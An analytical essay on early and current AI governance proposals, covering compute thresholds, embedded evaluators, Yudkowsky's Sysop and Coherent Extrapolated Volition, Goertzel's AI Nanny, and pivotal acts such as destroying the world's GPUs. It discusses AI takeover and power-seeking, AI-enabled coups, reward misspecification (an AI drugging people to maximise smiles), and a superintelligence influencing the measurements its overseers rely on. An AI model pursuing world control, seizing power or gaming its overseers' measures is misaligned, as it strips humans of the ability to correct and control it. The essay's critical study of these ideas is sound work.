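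Hibbard proposed catching violators by monitoring hardware and people. He noted that chip factories are much less widespread than chips. Manufacturers could build a control into every powerful chip that detected when it was working as part of a large cluster and shut it down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. He took the idea from an industry plan for copyright protection, which he opposed. Governments could also restrict sales of the most powerful chips to inspected computing centres. Monitoring people could help expose an ambitious project because it would need many experts, who may take bribes, fall out or inform on one another. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold and set up bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

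MIRI's 2025 draft contains a version of nearly all of this. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of chip makers, propose tamper-resistant controls on the chips, and want interviews and whistleblower programmes to cover the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills.

### Machines that value smiles

The requirement that those machines value human happiness was much worse than the enforcement plan. Hibbard wanted experts in human behaviour to train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. The program's output would then serve as the AI's reward.

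Yudkowsky objected at once that an AI could satisfy this rule by drugging everyone, or by filling space with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The rule would seem to work as long as the AI was too weak to replace people. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would form a model of the world that linked human happiness to family life, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never occurred to him to swap her for a doll and a tape recording.

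In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky later explained the difficulty with a story he said might not be true. Army researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It does well on pictures they held back from training but fails in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Any set of examples fits many different concepts, so a collection of smiles and frowns doesn't determine how a learner should classify a microscopic model of a smiling face. A weak AI never makes such models, so nobody corrects the mistake before the AI is powerful enough to make so many that corrections no longer matter.

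Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular kind of neural network. He also thought that a system with better-than-human recognition would not be fooled by toy faces. He had a point about ordinary cases, since modern image models easily tell a face from a sculpture of one. But a recogniser that works on ordinary photographs can fail badly when a powerful process searches for whatever scores highest, and researchers have often produced meaningless patterns that an image classifier labels with great confidence. Even an AI that recognised smiles perfectly would still pursue smiles rather than what people want.

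So the draft would have forced every licensed project in the country to use a design that might well be fatal, which is the danger Yudkowsky had seen in official theories of Friendliness two years earlier. He told the list that the mistake showed what democracy would do in such a case. "There is no divine right of democracy", he wrote, adding that Congress could not understand how little it knew. But a computer scientist had made the mistake, not Congress, and without regulation he would have been free to build the design. Yudkowsky partly recognized this, remarking that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture. By his own standards, that was a specific rule that would improve the odds. MIRI's draft now does something similar by restricting larger training runs to methods on an approved list.

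### Compute thresholds, then and now

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the amount or speed of computation a system uses. Hibbard's threshold was a speed, 10¹⁵ operations per second, and it applied to a machine regardless of how its owner had used it. Most modern thresholds are based on the total number of operations in a training run, the process that sets a model's internal numbers, however long it takes. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would perform about 3 × 10²² operations in a year.

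| Rule | Total for one training run | What happens above it | Time needed at 10¹⁵ per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues, monitored threshold | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 4 months |
| Scher and colleagues, strict threshold | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | 32 years |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents | 320 years |
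| US executive order (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | 3,200 years |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Published safety plans from the largest developers, and incident reports | 3,200 years |

MIRI's figures differ greatly from everyone else's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI's draft would forbid a new run of that size, but the same run would fall below the European threshold for presuming that a model is risky.

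Limits on computing speed persist because an inspector can find a building full of chips more easily than a finished calculation. The 2023 executive order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. MIRI's draft bans clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so Hibbard's limit equals one chip, MIRI's equals 16, and the executive order's reporting threshold equals about 100,000.

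The speed limit Hibbard picked was 25 times the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer at the time, a Japanese machine he cited as an example of where AI would first appear. He also thought that 10¹² operations per second would be plenty for a chip near an ordinary user, and a good phone now exceeds that. A fixed speed limit would have needed constant revision.

Totals also become outdated, for the opposite reason. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a threshold meant to hold ability steady has to fall by two-thirds each year, and eventually home computers exceed it. Hibbard knew something like this could happen. One of his "wild cards" was that Goertzel's project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. MIRI would address this by also restricting research on algorithms, which Hibbard had not proposed.

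MIRI's hardware limit also protects its compute ban far better than it protects its compute monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to reach the prohibited total of 10²⁴, but little more than a week to reach 10²², where monitoring is supposed to start.

### Inspectors in the design team

Companies have begun to invite in evaluators somewhat like Hibbard's embedded inspectors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its findings. METR had worked under tighter limits when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

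The reason for embedding people has changed since 2003. Hibbard wanted inspectors to check that a design followed the rule. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators have to watch the work as it happens. It argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally, and that much depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures.

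METR's November assessment was an early test of the new terms. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where Anthropic had cut something. But it reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers know that evidence was withheld, but they still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

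OpenAI followed in November with a narrower scheme involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad the pilot existed at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but agreed that it fell short of the pledge.

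A project that failed to convince Hibbard's inspectors would have been breaking the law. None of these evaluators has that power, so Anthropic can carry on even if METR publishes an alarming report about it.

### Whether the challenge has been met

The European and Californian laws are specific and carry fines, so a government can enforce them. It is less clear whether they improve the chances of a safe outcome. They make companies test, plan and report, which may expose a danger early enough for somebody to act, but a company can comply with all of it and still build a superintelligence that nobody controls. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the government tried to enforce a rule, but a government can also stop trying, as when a new president revoked the executive order less than fifteen months after it was issued.

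MIRI's draft is a stronger answer. Because it is a ban, inspectors only have to check that nobody is training a large AI, rather than judge whether an AI is benevolent. The draft would fail the 2001 standard, but the 2003 challenge required only better odds. Its cap on computing power also addresses an old worry that Yudkowsky had repeated to Hibbard, that abundant computing power would let people "brute-force" an AI they did not understand. On Yudkowsky's own premises, Hibbard's draft would have been a reasonable reply to the challenge if he had removed the happiness clause and turned the threshold into a prohibition.

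Two problems cast serious doubt on that conclusion. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so any threshold is a guess. And a cap by itself delays superintelligence without making it safer. It improves the chances of a good outcome only if people use the time to learn how to build superintelligence safely, or to decide not to build it.

Hibbard was not the only person near these circles who wanted regulation. James Hughes, a sociologist who became executive director of the World Transhumanist Association in 2004, had argued in a 2001 paper, *Relinquishment or Regulation*, that governments should handle AI much as they had handled earlier dangerous technologies, through state agencies and international cooperation. His book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) argued more broadly for a democratic transhumanism, in which the state would make new technologies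 safe and available to everyone. Hughes's position shows that someone could share most of Yudkowsky's hopes for the future but disagree with him about Congress.

By 2006 Yudkowsky had disowned the ideas of *Creating Friendly AI* and was holding himself to higher technical standards, but his disagreement with Hibbard had hardly changed. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard seemed to regard Friendly AI as a fairly easy theoretical problem and politics as the main issue. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky had no politics at all. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written for a conference at Stanford, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anybody else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone would enforce its design except through government.

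## Friendly AI in place of political institutions

Hibbard had some reason to suspect that the institute's plans would put an AI in charge of the world. Between 2001 and 2011, Yudkowsky and Goertzel both described AIs that would keep the peace, police dangerous technology and, in one version, divide up the solar system. But they also tried to keep the programmers from ending up in charge.

### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

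In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped his work would produce what he called the Transition Guide, a Friendly AI able to affect the world in ways no group of humans could. He thought it could gain material power quickly. If it worked out how proteins fold, for example, it could design molecular machines and order DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories. It would then have to judge how much of humanity's future it should decide.

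He expected the Guide to become a Sysop, an operating system for the solar system. It would let every living person either upload and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system or stay on Earth. People could do nearly anything with their own share of matter, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

Yudkowsky reached this idea by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads living in independent computers called polises. Suppose each new superhuman AI runs its own polis, and people move to whichever one has the values they like. Most of these AIs are good and a few shut themselves away, but sooner or later one is an aggressor and devours everybody who isn't already behind another AI's impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.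 If each new AI independently had a one in a thousand chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 63% after a thousand AIs and over 99% after five thousand.

Perfect defences would protect the existing polises, but they would also let the rulers of a sealed polis create trillions of minds and torture them, because nobody outside could break in. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis". A Sysop would run underneath every community and stop anyone who tried to attack or abuse another mind.

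These are good arguments for some common authority over who may create a superhuman AI, but that authority need not be an AI. The existing polises could agree to inspect each new polis and demand access before it sealed itself. The Sysop is also a superhuman AI, so creating it carries the same risk as creating any other, and everyone's future would depend on that one attempt.

Yudkowsky regarded a Sysop as a means and did not insist on one. He thought that if no single entity could be trusted with power, a Friendly AI would recognise this and set up many independent civilisations instead. That is reassuring only if the AI is already Friendly, because an AI with slightly wrong values would use those values to judge whether it deserved to rule.

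He trusted such an AI with power because he thought that power corrupts only humans, who evolved to abuse it. He therefore saw no good reason for the Guide not to seek as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. But an AI does not have to be corrupt to seek power, since power is useful for almost any goal. An AI could also acquire human vices without evolving them, since today's language models learn from human writing.

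### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The Sysop proposal left it unclear whose wishes the AI should serve when people disagree or are mistaken. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not give him what he wants. Yudkowsky proposed that, instead of following requests literally, the AI should act on what all of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together.

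In principle, the AI would model each person's mind and predict what that person would think after learning more, reflecting for a year, or maturing for fifty years. It would also model how people influence one another. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred and would then be horrified by the murder, the AI would not count the murder among Fred's real wishes.

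When people's extrapolated wishes conflicted, the AI would consider how strong and clear each wish was, as well as how many people shared it. A mild, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, Yudkowsky thought this would probably justify protecting cheesecakes but not filling everybody's life with them. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut down.

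He expected many conflicts to disappear, because they rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought hatreds would cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, would add up. This is plausible for hatred, but two peoples who each want sole possession of a holy city might still want it after learning all the facts.

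Yudkowsky demoted these rules within two days of drafting them. He worried that an AI required to compromise could never escape a bad first design, and now thought that a strong enough consensus might need the power to rewrite the whole system. He admitted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, but he would not add a bill of rights to prevent this. He thought that doing so would amount to taking over the world, and that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. The people who write an ordinary constitution may be just as fallible, but later generations can amend it, and a mistreated minority can resist or leave.

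The design was also meant to remove any reason for people to fight over the AI's goals. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Everyone else would tell the builders to ignore Dennis. If the builders also deleted each adviser's name from the advice, each adviser could recommend only a general rule. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device when he asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

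Yudkowsky tested the idea with a thought experiment about a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant enough to build a Friendly AI and afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. The American would never agree to obey the Qur'an, so they advise him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include everyone else in the world. If they follow their own advice, they build the same AI as he does.

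But the terrorists accept this procedure because they expect to win. They think that people who knew more would become Muslims. Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome before the AI started, but he wanted the terrorists to surround this step with safeguards so that they would not discover "that we'll all end up as atheists" and be tempted to meddle. The settlement would then depend on the terrorists not seeing the result, which hides the reason to fight without removing it.

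### The singleton and the AI Nanny

A Sysop is one example of a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. So could a moral code, if enough people followed it and enforced it on others. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

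The main attraction of a singleton is that it can solve global coordination problems. It could prevent arms races, a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and extreme inequality if one group gained a decisive technological lead. A world republic could in principle do this too, so the need for coordination does not by itself favour a technical answer over a political one.

Bostrom also warned that the safeguards against a bad state would not work against a bad singleton. A bad state's people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene or overtake it, and better-run societies can serve as models for reform. Surveillance and mind control might also make a bad singleton permanent.

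Ben Goertzel wanted a temporary AI guardian. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would help abolish disease and scarcity, and would stop anyone developing technology that threatened its mission. Its programming would strongly discourage it from raising its own intelligence quickly, and within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Meanwhile, people would work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted.

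In his argument, Goertzel assumed that nobody can stop technology advancing, that individuals and small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that humans will become less able to monitor the danger. He also assumed that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that will predictably bring about a good long-term future, and that a permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable. In a 2012 journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

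The fourth premise is the most doubtful. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of Yudkowsky's institute objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's list of goals supports their objection. The Nanny must avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance, so it has to predict what better-informed people would want, which is a large part of Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Goertzel was probably right that an AI's goals are easier to keep fixed if it isn't rapidly redesigning itself. But somebody has to give it the right goals first, and it has to be powerful enough to police the whole world.

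### The argument that there is nothing to fight over

The claim with which Yudkowsky had answered Hibbard in 2003, that there was nothing to fight over, needs three premises:

1. Anyone who knows how to give an AI any values they choose also knows how to give it fair ones.
2. Anyone who does not know how will build an AI that does something they did not intend, and it will destroy everyone, including them.
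3. Anyone who does know how will choose to make the AI fair.

If all three are true, nobody gains by fighting over whose values the AI will have. The second premise is the most persuasive, at least for an AI that rapidly becomes far more powerful than humanity. A dictator who cannot control such an AI gains nothing from being the one to start it. Yudkowsky wrote that people who fight over its values are only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

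The first premise may be false, because an AI that obeys one person could be much easier to build than one that works out what humanity would want. In 2003 Yudkowsky thought it would not be hard to devise a fair procedure once somebody had a working theory of Friendly AI. A year later he said that finding something nice for the AI to do was a harder theoretical problem than keeping its goals stable, though not the hardest problem of all.

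The third premise is about people's motives. Yudkowsky argued that anyone capable of building a Friendly AI would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma deeply enough to find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. But a group about to gain overwhelming power is not playing that game with the rest of humanity, because nobody else will be able to reward or punish it, and a good understanding of game theory would help the group notice this.

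A group that could align an AI to itself, and is willing to, can choose between a selfish AI and a fair one. If alignment works with probability *s* and a catastrophe is worth zero, the group expects *s* × *R* from the selfish AI and *s* × *F* from the fair one, where *R* is the value it puts on ruling the world and *F* the value it puts on a fair outcome. Since *s* is the same for both, even a 90% chance of catastrophe gives the group no reason to prefer the fair AI, although it is an excellent reason to build neither. If the selfish AI is easier to align, the risk of catastrophe favours choosing it. With a 60% chance of success for the selfish AI and 40% for the fair one, the group will choose the selfish one unless it values the fair outcome at least one and a half times as much as ruling the world.

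The Sysop scenario suggests the reply that *F* might be almost as large as *R*. Someone who already has a six-billionth of the solar system may not care much about getting more, so a little decency could decide the choice. This is fairly convincing for people who want wealth or long life, but it fails for people who want to be obeyed, to make everyone share their religion or to take revenge, because no amount of matter can satisfy both them and their victims.

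Yudkowsky mostly set such people aside. In 2004 he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who had moral caution as well as technical skill. He also excluded the Dennises before asking whether the remaining projects had anything to fight over, and even then he said he didn't know. He thought well-meaning researchers were far more likely to destroy the world by accident first. That may be right, but it only makes accidents the more urgent danger.

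Governments seem to think superintelligence is worth fighting over. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the mere possibility of one country dominating the world through superintelligence could set off an arms race. They cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first. They see three dangers in such a race: a rival might win it, it might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. The last is what Yudkowsky calls suicide, but the other two arise because a country that could control its AI might gain a great deal.

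A group might also seize a single country using AI far short of superintelligence. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that did those jobs and answered to one leader would remove that obstacle. Yudkowsky's warning still partly applies, because the leader would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and would have few loyal humans left to control it. A coup could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. But even if the AI reliably carried out the coup and then obeyed its leader, which would count as alignment in the narrow sense, the result would be disastrous for everyone else.

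### Authority, consent and checks

Nobody had authorised these projects to decide the future of the species. Yudkowsky agreed that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and admitted that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He answered that the builders should restrain themselves. They could switch the AI off before the final launch but not steer it, and if its first design failed they could try perhaps two more. This answer limits what the builders can do with their position but does not explain who gave it to them.

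In 2001 Yudkowsky had even favoured secrecy, because he feared a worldwide panic. If a project was in the middle of a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call his institute's expert on Friendliness, who should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. Goertzel preferred an open, international and democratic project, partly because people who suspected the developers of hiding an override might kidnap and torture them for the password.

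Companies now face a version of this objection when they train AI models to follow written principles, which they call a constitution. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) questions the legitimacy of private constitutions and proposes public constitution-making and courts for AI. Such a process could give the builders real authority, but it would need working political institutions before there was an AI to replace them.

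Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI would do what people would want on reflection, which might seem to stand in for their consent. Yudkowsky would not let one human treat another this way. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He made an exception for AI because he expected it to predict people far better than humans can, and because he did not think it kind to give Fred a genie that would obey a fatal request. He denied that the AI would have any moral authority, and hoped it would provide "emergency first aid" and let people vote directly once they were wise enough.

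Even an accurate prediction that people would consent is not the same as their consent, just as a perfect opinion poll does not elect a president. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but those patients cannot be asked, whereas humanity can. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a similar point about present-day systems, arguing that treating an AI as legitimate because it is well aligned "mistakes performance for authorization".

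Checking the AI's power would be hard even with everyone's consent. Yudkowsky saw a problem with letting the Last Judge veto the outcome, because much of what Americans of 2000 took for granted, including interracial marriage, would have horrified Americans of 1800. The judge would therefore have to be unusually tolerant, and would have no further say once the AI was irrevocably running. Goertzel considered what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny took control, and answered only "Oops."

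A milder arrangement might leave people more control. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examined a superintelligence with a limited mandate, a human override and regular votes on whether to renew it, and assumed that it at least tried to do its job. Rost applied six tests: legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to correct or shut down the AI, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience if it failed. The arrangement had structural failures on four. Rost thought better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience, perhaps by having several AIs check one another.

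The other two, legitimacy and domination, are harder. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used, so a perfectly kind AI could still dominate them. Legislators can keep an independent central bank in check because they can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint a new one. Rost argues that these checks would fail together with a superintelligence, because they all depend on overseers who can understand and judge what they oversee.

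Rost argues that tests drawn from democratic theory were not bound to fail an AI ruler, because they give mixed results for human institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that someone who cares only about outcomes should accept them. Rost responds that outcomes also need judging, and an AI that understands the measurements better than its overseers could influence those measurements.

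Yudkowsky and Goertzel also defended their proposals by arguing that the alternatives were worse. Goertzel called his Nanny "odious" and asked for a less odious realistic option. If the only alternative is extinction, most people would probably accept an illegitimate guardian. But an emergency justifies only what is needed to end it, and that may be much less than a government for the solar system. This is one attraction of the pivotal act, a single decisive action that MIRI's leaders later adopted as a more limited goal.

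## Strategies that need only a few people, and the pivotal act

The Sysop and the AI Nanny were both plans for a small group to settle everyone else's future. Yudkowsky (2007) thought a small group had the best chance, and explained why in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a draft that became a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He classified plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate.

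### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so a single defector can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to do a particular job.

Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were hopeless. Majoritarian ones sometimes work, he wrote, but only for people who have decades to build a movement and defeat its opponents, and who get lucky several times. He warned that history books make such movements look more successful than they are, because they mostly leave out the ones that failed. In his view, nobody should start such a campaign unless they were willing to spend their whole life on it, and even one life wouldn't be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for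 a research project was also hard, but vastly easier than changing world politics.

He applied the same scheme to technologies. A few people can speed up a technology they like, but slowing one down takes a majority, and stopping one tends to take everybody. He had made this case for selective support and against relinquishment before, in a version that also insulted Congress.

Which kind of strategy AI calls for depends on how much a single AI can do. Yudkowsky considered four possibilities.

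| What one hostile AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited damage | Protect people from a few hostile AIs, if most AIs are Friendly | Most projects get Friendliness right (majoritarian) |
| Limited damage | Hold off any number of hostile AIs, even if there is only one Friendly AI working with human institutions | Somebody builds one Friendly AI (easy local) |
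| Destroy humanity, if it comes first | Prevent hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, if a Friendly AI comes first | The first AI is Friendly (difficult local) |
| Destroy humanity, even if Friendly AIs resist | Nothing that stops people building more AIs | Every AI is Friendly, forever (unanimous) |

He thought the third row was the most likely because he expected a hard takeoff. If the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement soon becomes unstoppable, only one project has to get Friendliness right, and only once. But it has to succeed on its first attempt, before a less careful project passes the threshold.

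The belief that a small team could build such an AI supported this choice in two ways. It meant that a modest sum might buy a chance of deciding the outcome, and it made a halt look impossible, as the idea of a lone hacker had in 2001. If AI takes resources that only a few companies and governments have, the local strategy loses both advantages. Yudkowsky wrote that people can no more decide whether one defector can cause a global catastrophe than they can decide the speed of light. But what a defector can do depends partly on the hardware they can get, and people do decide who may buy it.

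Yudkowsky was less certain in this chapter than the plan's later reputation suggests. He wrote that if intelligence did not jump sharply, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly. Laws might then help, for example by requiring researchers to publish their plans for Friendliness or by penalising those whose AIs cause damage. He preferred to prepare for sharp jumps because an AI designed to stay Friendly through one should also stay Friendly without one.

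That is a good argument about engineering, but it doesn't apply to politics. He says himself that a majoritarian strategy takes decades. Anyone who waits to see whether takeoff is slow before starting a political movement will probably start too late, so people needed to be working on the fallback from the beginning.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, used "local" in a different sense. They called a solution local if it makes one particular AI safe, and global if it ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. On this definition alignment is a local solution, because aligning one laboratory's AI perfectly doesn't make another laboratory's AI safe. It becomes global only if something spreads it, such as an international agreement or a first AI powerful enough to prevent all the others. Yudkowsky's plan relied on a first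 AI of this kind, so it was global by this definition, even though it was local in the sense of needing only a few people.

Turchin and colleagues sorted global solutions into four groups: no advanced AI, one dominant AI, many AIs that police one another, and humans who become part of the AI. They had little hope for a ban, which they thought would require something close to a world government. They also considered relying on one dominant AI dangerous. If an American AI shut down a Chinese project, this might count as an act of war under international law, and a country that saw it coming might launch a nuclear strike first. They warned that even intending to build such an AI could attract the attention of secret services, and could keep a safety theory from spreading if people associated it with a plan to take over the world.

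This weakens the main attraction of a local strategy. A small group may not need anybody's permission to carry out its plan, but other people can still find out about it and react.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Around 2015 Yudkowsky began using "pivotal" for events that decide long-run outcomes. The original definition covered disasters as well as successes, but this confused people, and in late 2021 he agreed to limit "pivotal act" to successes. A pivotal act is now defined as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, people use the term for an action that secures success or drastically raises the chance of it.

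Yudkowsky called this a guarded definition, meaning he thought it unusually discourteous to stretch it. He worried about what happens when a funder who fears extinction offers grants for "AI safety". It is much easier to write a paper on driverless lorries and unemployment than to work out how to make a smarter-than-human AI safe. An applicant with such a paper could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. All of this may be true, but a chain like this can connect almost anything to the fate of the world.

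He explained the definition with a deck of cards, as he had done for the polises in 2001. The aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones bad, and humanity keeps dealing until an ace turns up. The other cards are weaker AIs and lesser events, which leave the game as it was. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be, he wrote, highly desirable but not pivotal.

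In his best-known example of a card that changes the odds, somebody builds an AI that can make advanced nanotechnology but cannot model human minds in any detail. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as uploads at 10,000 times normal speed. The uploads still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. But they could do a century of work in less than four days, and a six-month lead over rival projects would give each of them 5,000 years. A group that had been in an even race would then have ample time to check its work.

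The example assumes that the uploads stay sane and keep cooperating for thousands of years, and that AI research can make a lot of progress without experiments in the slower world outside. It also assumes that the AI that made them was safe enough to use.

Keeping the definition of a pivotal act strict has a drawback, because many small improvements can add up to a large one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and there are fifty measures, each of which removes 2% of whatever risk remains. The first lowers the risk by one percentage point, the same size of change that Yudkowsky declined to call pivotal. A funder who supported only pivotal acts would reject all fifty measures, even though together they would lower the risk to about 18%.

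Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that the benefits of real measures rarely add up this way, because many measures can fail together. If a hard takeoff defeats one law about testing AI models, it probably defeats the other forty-nine as well. A list of helpful activities may never add up to a plan for ending the danger, and asking which act would end it is a good way to notice this. But the strength of this reply depends on how sudden and total the danger is, which the definition of a pivotal act doesn't establish.

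### From a perfect AI to one limited task

At the end of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that people must create AI as "the exact application of an exact art". The Friendly AI he had in mind would improve itself repeatedly without changing its goals, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition would determine what it did with the future. The pivotal act requires less of the builders, because an AI meant for one task does not need a goal based on what humanity would want on reflection. It only has to do the task without doing anything terrible on the way. Humans could then take their time over the rest.

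Designers then had to choose an act such that an AI able to do that and little else would be much safer to build. Yudkowsky did not think this was easy. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is safe but cannot save the world, and most tasks that would make a real difference seem to need general intelligence.

The usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the specialised chips that run most advanced AI. Yudkowsky has used it as a stand-in to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be, and has not named the acts he would prefer. He also saw it as an advantage that the example sounds as alarming as it is. Destroying the GPUs would be incomplete as a real plan because people could build new ones. It would be pivotal only if something prevented that, or if somebody used the delay to make the world safe.

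In a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that "There are no pivotal weak acts." He reasoned that an AI able to stop every other project in the world would have to be very powerful, so it could not be safe by virtue of being weak. If weak means were enough, people could use them today without waiting for AI. They can't, he argued, because other people of roughly equal ability do not want to be stopped.

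The smaller aim still required alignment. It removed the need to specify everything humans value, but somebody would still have to control an AI that could overpower the rest of the world's AI projects, including government-backed ones, and nobody has shown how to do that either.

The argument also assumes that the opposition stays the same. An act that requires enormous power against the will of the United States and China may require very little if both agree to it. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, published on Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky published his definition, argues that a solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. One reader of Critch's work on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, wrote that somebody who can build an aligned superintelligence in a basement needs no political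 ability, while an immortal emperor of the world needs no technical ability. The reader thought neither was plausible and that any realistic plan would need some of both.

Technical solutionism tends to favor strategies that need only a few people. The more MIRI's researchers doubted that they could align a powerful AI, the more political ability their plans required.

### A theorem prover and a treaty

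One of Yudkowsky's test cases is an AI that only proves theorems. To stop it from influencing anybody, its operators choose the theorems in advance, have a simple program check each proof, and throw the proofs away unread. They learn only that a given statement is provable from the standard axioms of mathematics. Yudkowsky judged that this AI would not be pivotal, because he knew of no theorem whose provability would save the world. Better mathematics might help alignment research, but only as one contribution among many. He added that MIRI would make the theorem prover a high priority if somebody thought of a clever enough use for it.

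An early list of events that were not pivotal included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem then unsolved for more than 150 years. Yudkowsky's judgement about such results has held up so far. In 2026 AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs of some of the most famous theorems in mathematics, but no one has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

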